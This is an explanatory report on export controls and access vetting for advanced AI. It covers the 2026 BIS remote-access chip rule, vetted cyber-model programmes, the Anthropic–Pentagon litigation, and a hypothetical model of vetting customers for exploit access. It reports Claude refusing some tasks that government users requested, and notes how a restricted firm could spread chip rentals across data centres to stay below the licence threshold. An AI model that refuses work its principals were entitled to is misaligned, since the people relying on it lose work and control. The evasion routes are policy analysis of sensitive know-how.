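"Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. BIS can also infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. Its guidance lists warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. A seller who notices such a mismatch must ask about it before shipping.

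European exporters have to act when they are "aware" of a prohibited use. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on surveillance exports, this means positive knowledge, so a mere possibility is not enough, though exporters must take steps to inform themselves. Article 5 also applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance of people, so the buyer's purpose matters only if the item meets that design test. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside the article even if a secret police force used it to read intercepted messages.

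### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Before November 2026, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

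The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this route on 19 November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to have a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is.

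Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total across all the chips involved. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order. The new threshold seems to apply to the combined use of a data centre's restricted customers, so ten Chinese firms that each rent 80 H100s would exceed it.

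BIS counts sites together if they share resources and workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between them. It counts unconnected data centres separately, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five such centres without any centre needing a licence. The company would have trouble training one large model across all five, but it could run copies of a finished model at each.

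The control can also begin long after the sale. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a chip that never moves while a customer in a restricted country logs in and rents its computing power. Suppose a data centre in Dubai buys 1,000 H100s to serve a local bank, then rents them all to a company in Beijing. The data centre needs a licence at that point, even if it never dealt with the original exporter. Jones Day adds that the rule covers indirect service, such as when a permitted customer uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company.

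One exclusion depends on what the system is for rather than who uses it. A Chinese online shop can use the chips for a system that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale quotes the condition that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this. If the system also writes product descriptions, the exclusion no longer applies. BIS could draft this exclusion because a recommendation system can have a single function, but a general-purpose model could never meet the condition.

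The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule prevents companies from circumventing existing restrictions. BIS argues that its October 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" in China already covered chips in third countries that served Chinese customers, though many operators thought they were complying. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

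### Vetted access to AI models

AI developers apply their own user controls by giving customers who prove that they are defenders a stronger model or looser safeguards. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government could test at first (Mondaq, 2026). Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It selected organisations whose repairs would protect many other people, which is a sensible use of limited access but leaves out most defenders.

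OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, is open to more people. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need still more permissive models must request an invitation. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures leave out applicants it turned away, so readers cannot tell from them how many honest defenders fail the checks. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also offers defenders models and tools for finding and fixing flaws.

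| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get in | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Individuals, teams and invited researchers |
| What the developer considers | The organisation and the software it protects | Identity, and more evidence of defensive work for the most permissive models |
| What changes | Access to Mythos models, with weaker safeguards than Fable 5 | Fewer refusals of security requests, and for some users a model tuned for security work |

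OpenAI forbids even vetted users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation. Enforcing these rules requires monitoring, and OpenAI has warned that its most permissive models may be less available to customers who want it to retain no data, or who use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less about the user.

That condition is awkward for defenders whose work is confidential. A bank may not want an outside company to keep descriptions of unrepaired flaws in its systems, because a thief could use them. But without those records, the developer would have to trust that a customer was still behaving well months after being approved.

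Vetting also favours people backed by institutions. A bank can prove its identity and assign an employee to complete the forms, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no company, office or security certificate. Some independent researchers publish under pseudonyms and would have to give those up. OpenAI can check a volunteer's identity cheaply, but the check is weaker evidence of purpose than a corporate contract.

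When the government first let some organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the reported list consisted of American companies and federal agencies. Foreign defenders, such as a German hospital or a Japanese power company, had no comparable access, though their systems might run the same vulnerable software. Mondaq also reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. The company could use this information to comply with another order without shutting everyone out, but nationality is a poor guide to whether someone intends to break into a computer.

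### Who decides which uses are lawful

Vetted access assumes that the developer can say which purposes are acceptable. The Pentagon rejected this idea when it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put models on its classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It accepted military work in general but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

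Both exceptions can cover lawful activity. American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine it into detailed records of millions of people. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Mondaq reports that Anthropic considered its model too unreliable to make lethal decisions without a person.

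Anthropic can monitor activity on its commercial service in real time and intervene. The government version, Claude Gov, records risks, but Anthropic cannot see the records or intervene. It therefore had to control these uses through the contract and the model's training.

Negotiations failed in February 2026. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The designations relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

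On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". But she held that the broader measures punished Anthropic for its public statements, denied it fair notice and broke the rules for administrative decisions. Under the statute, a supply-chain risk must come from an adversary, and a company that openly enforced its contract in good faith did not qualify.

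She also found the government's fear of sabotage hard to believe when officials were discussing using Mythos for sensitive work. Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers argument and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The court held 2–1 that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive.

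MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in his opinion that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude would fail to act when needed. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation.

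That is a fair concern about any weapon whose supplier can limit what it does, but it is a weaker reason to treat a supplier that disclosed its limits in advance like one that hid a fault in its software. Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in dissent that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

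The two rulings can both stand because the statutes differ. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while the wider measures that Judge Lin cancelled have no effect. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, the government might use it against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency says it needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

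Seventeen former national security officials warned that this would discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Developers could face penalties whether officials consider their safeguards too weak or too strict. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models because officials thought people could get past their safeguards, while the Pentagon was excluding the company over limits it would not remove.

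Varona (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

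An "all lawful uses" standard depends on who decides what is lawful. On classified work, the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide, and neither Anthropic nor the public would see the decision. Anthropic's exceptions, on the other hand, let a private company refuse uses that elected lawmakers had not prohibited. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no comparable agreement for AI models, avoids much of this conflict because states negotiated the permitted purposes and assigned inspections to an outside body.

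### The example model with checks on its customers

Suppose the company gives everyone ordinary patches but reserves working exploits for vetted customers. To qualify, a customer must prove their identity and show that they control the code, for example by adding a specified file to the project. Of the 990 honest customers, 792 pass. The other 198 fail the checks or never apply. One intruder gets through with a stolen account.

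| | Honest customers | Intruders | Share who are intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted | 792 | 1 | 0.13% |
| Not vetted | 198 | 9 | 4.3% |

In the earlier calculation, refusing did less damage than providing exploits once intruders exceeded a certain share of customers. That threshold was about 0.25 percent if no intruder could succeed without the model, and 2.4 percent if nine in ten could. When all customers were in one group and 1 percent were intruders, the right decision depended on which assumption was true. After vetting divides customers into two groups, the company should give exploits to the first and refuse the second under either assumption.

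No threshold, design test or classifier could separate these two groups. The company also does not have to find the hacking ability inside the model or decide whether hacking is the model's main purpose.

The result depends on how well the checks work. If three intruders passed instead of one, they would make up 0.38 percent of the vetted group, and on the first assumption the company should refuse that group too. The 198 honest customers left out would lose at most $500 each, or $99,000 in all. That loss is smaller than the harm prevented, but it would fall mainly on small firms and independent researchers.

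A version of the treaty's rule on quantities could help after the company admits a customer. The company could ask each customer which programs they maintain and compare the answer with their later requests. Someone who maintains one online shop has no obvious need for exploits against the software of 40 other companies. A penetration-testing firm might need them, so it would require a larger allowance and would have to show that its clients had agreed to the testing.

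An end-use control like those in part 744 would require less of the company. The company knows that about 10 of its 1,000 customers are intruders, but any particular customer has only a 1 percent chance of being one. That is not awareness of a high probability, so the control would not require the company to refuse anyone until something about an account raised suspicion. Lawmakers who wanted identity checks would have to require them explicitly, as the November rule does for data centres.

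The design of the safeguard could also matter for government customers. The D.C. Circuit was concerned with limits that Anthropic had trained into Claude. If the company puts its limits in a separate classifier and lets an approved agency switch it off, the agency has less reason to fear an unexpected refusal. But the company can then rely only on the contract to stop uses it objects to.

### Stolen accounts and copied weights

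An identity check can confirm that a person exists without confirming that the applicant is that person. In 2024 the American security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative who passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity. An AI developer checking thousands of customers is unlikely to examine each one as closely as an employer examines a job applicant.

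A stolen account is even harder to detect because it comes with the real owner's history. Vetted accounts are also more attractive to steal, because they give an intruder help that ordinary accounts would not. Physical security keys make theft harder, and monitoring can flag a sudden change in behaviour. Neither does much to stop an employee of an approved company from misusing their own login. A developer that approves a firm with 5,000 programmers relies on the firm to know what all of them are doing.

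Checks on users offer the least protection once customers can download the weights. An inspector can compare the chlorine a chemical plant bought with what the plant made, because production uses up the chlorine, but weights can be copied without limit. The company could supply weights only to vetted customers under contract, yet one leak would give them to people it had never checked. If it published the weights openly, it would have no list of customers, and most end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR would not apply, because published software generally falls outside those regulations.

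The company could publish the base weights and keep the adapter and harness behind identity checks. On the hypothetical hacking benchmark, the weights alone score 60 and the full product scores 75. The checks would restrict access to that 15-point improvement until someone else built a similar adapter and harness.
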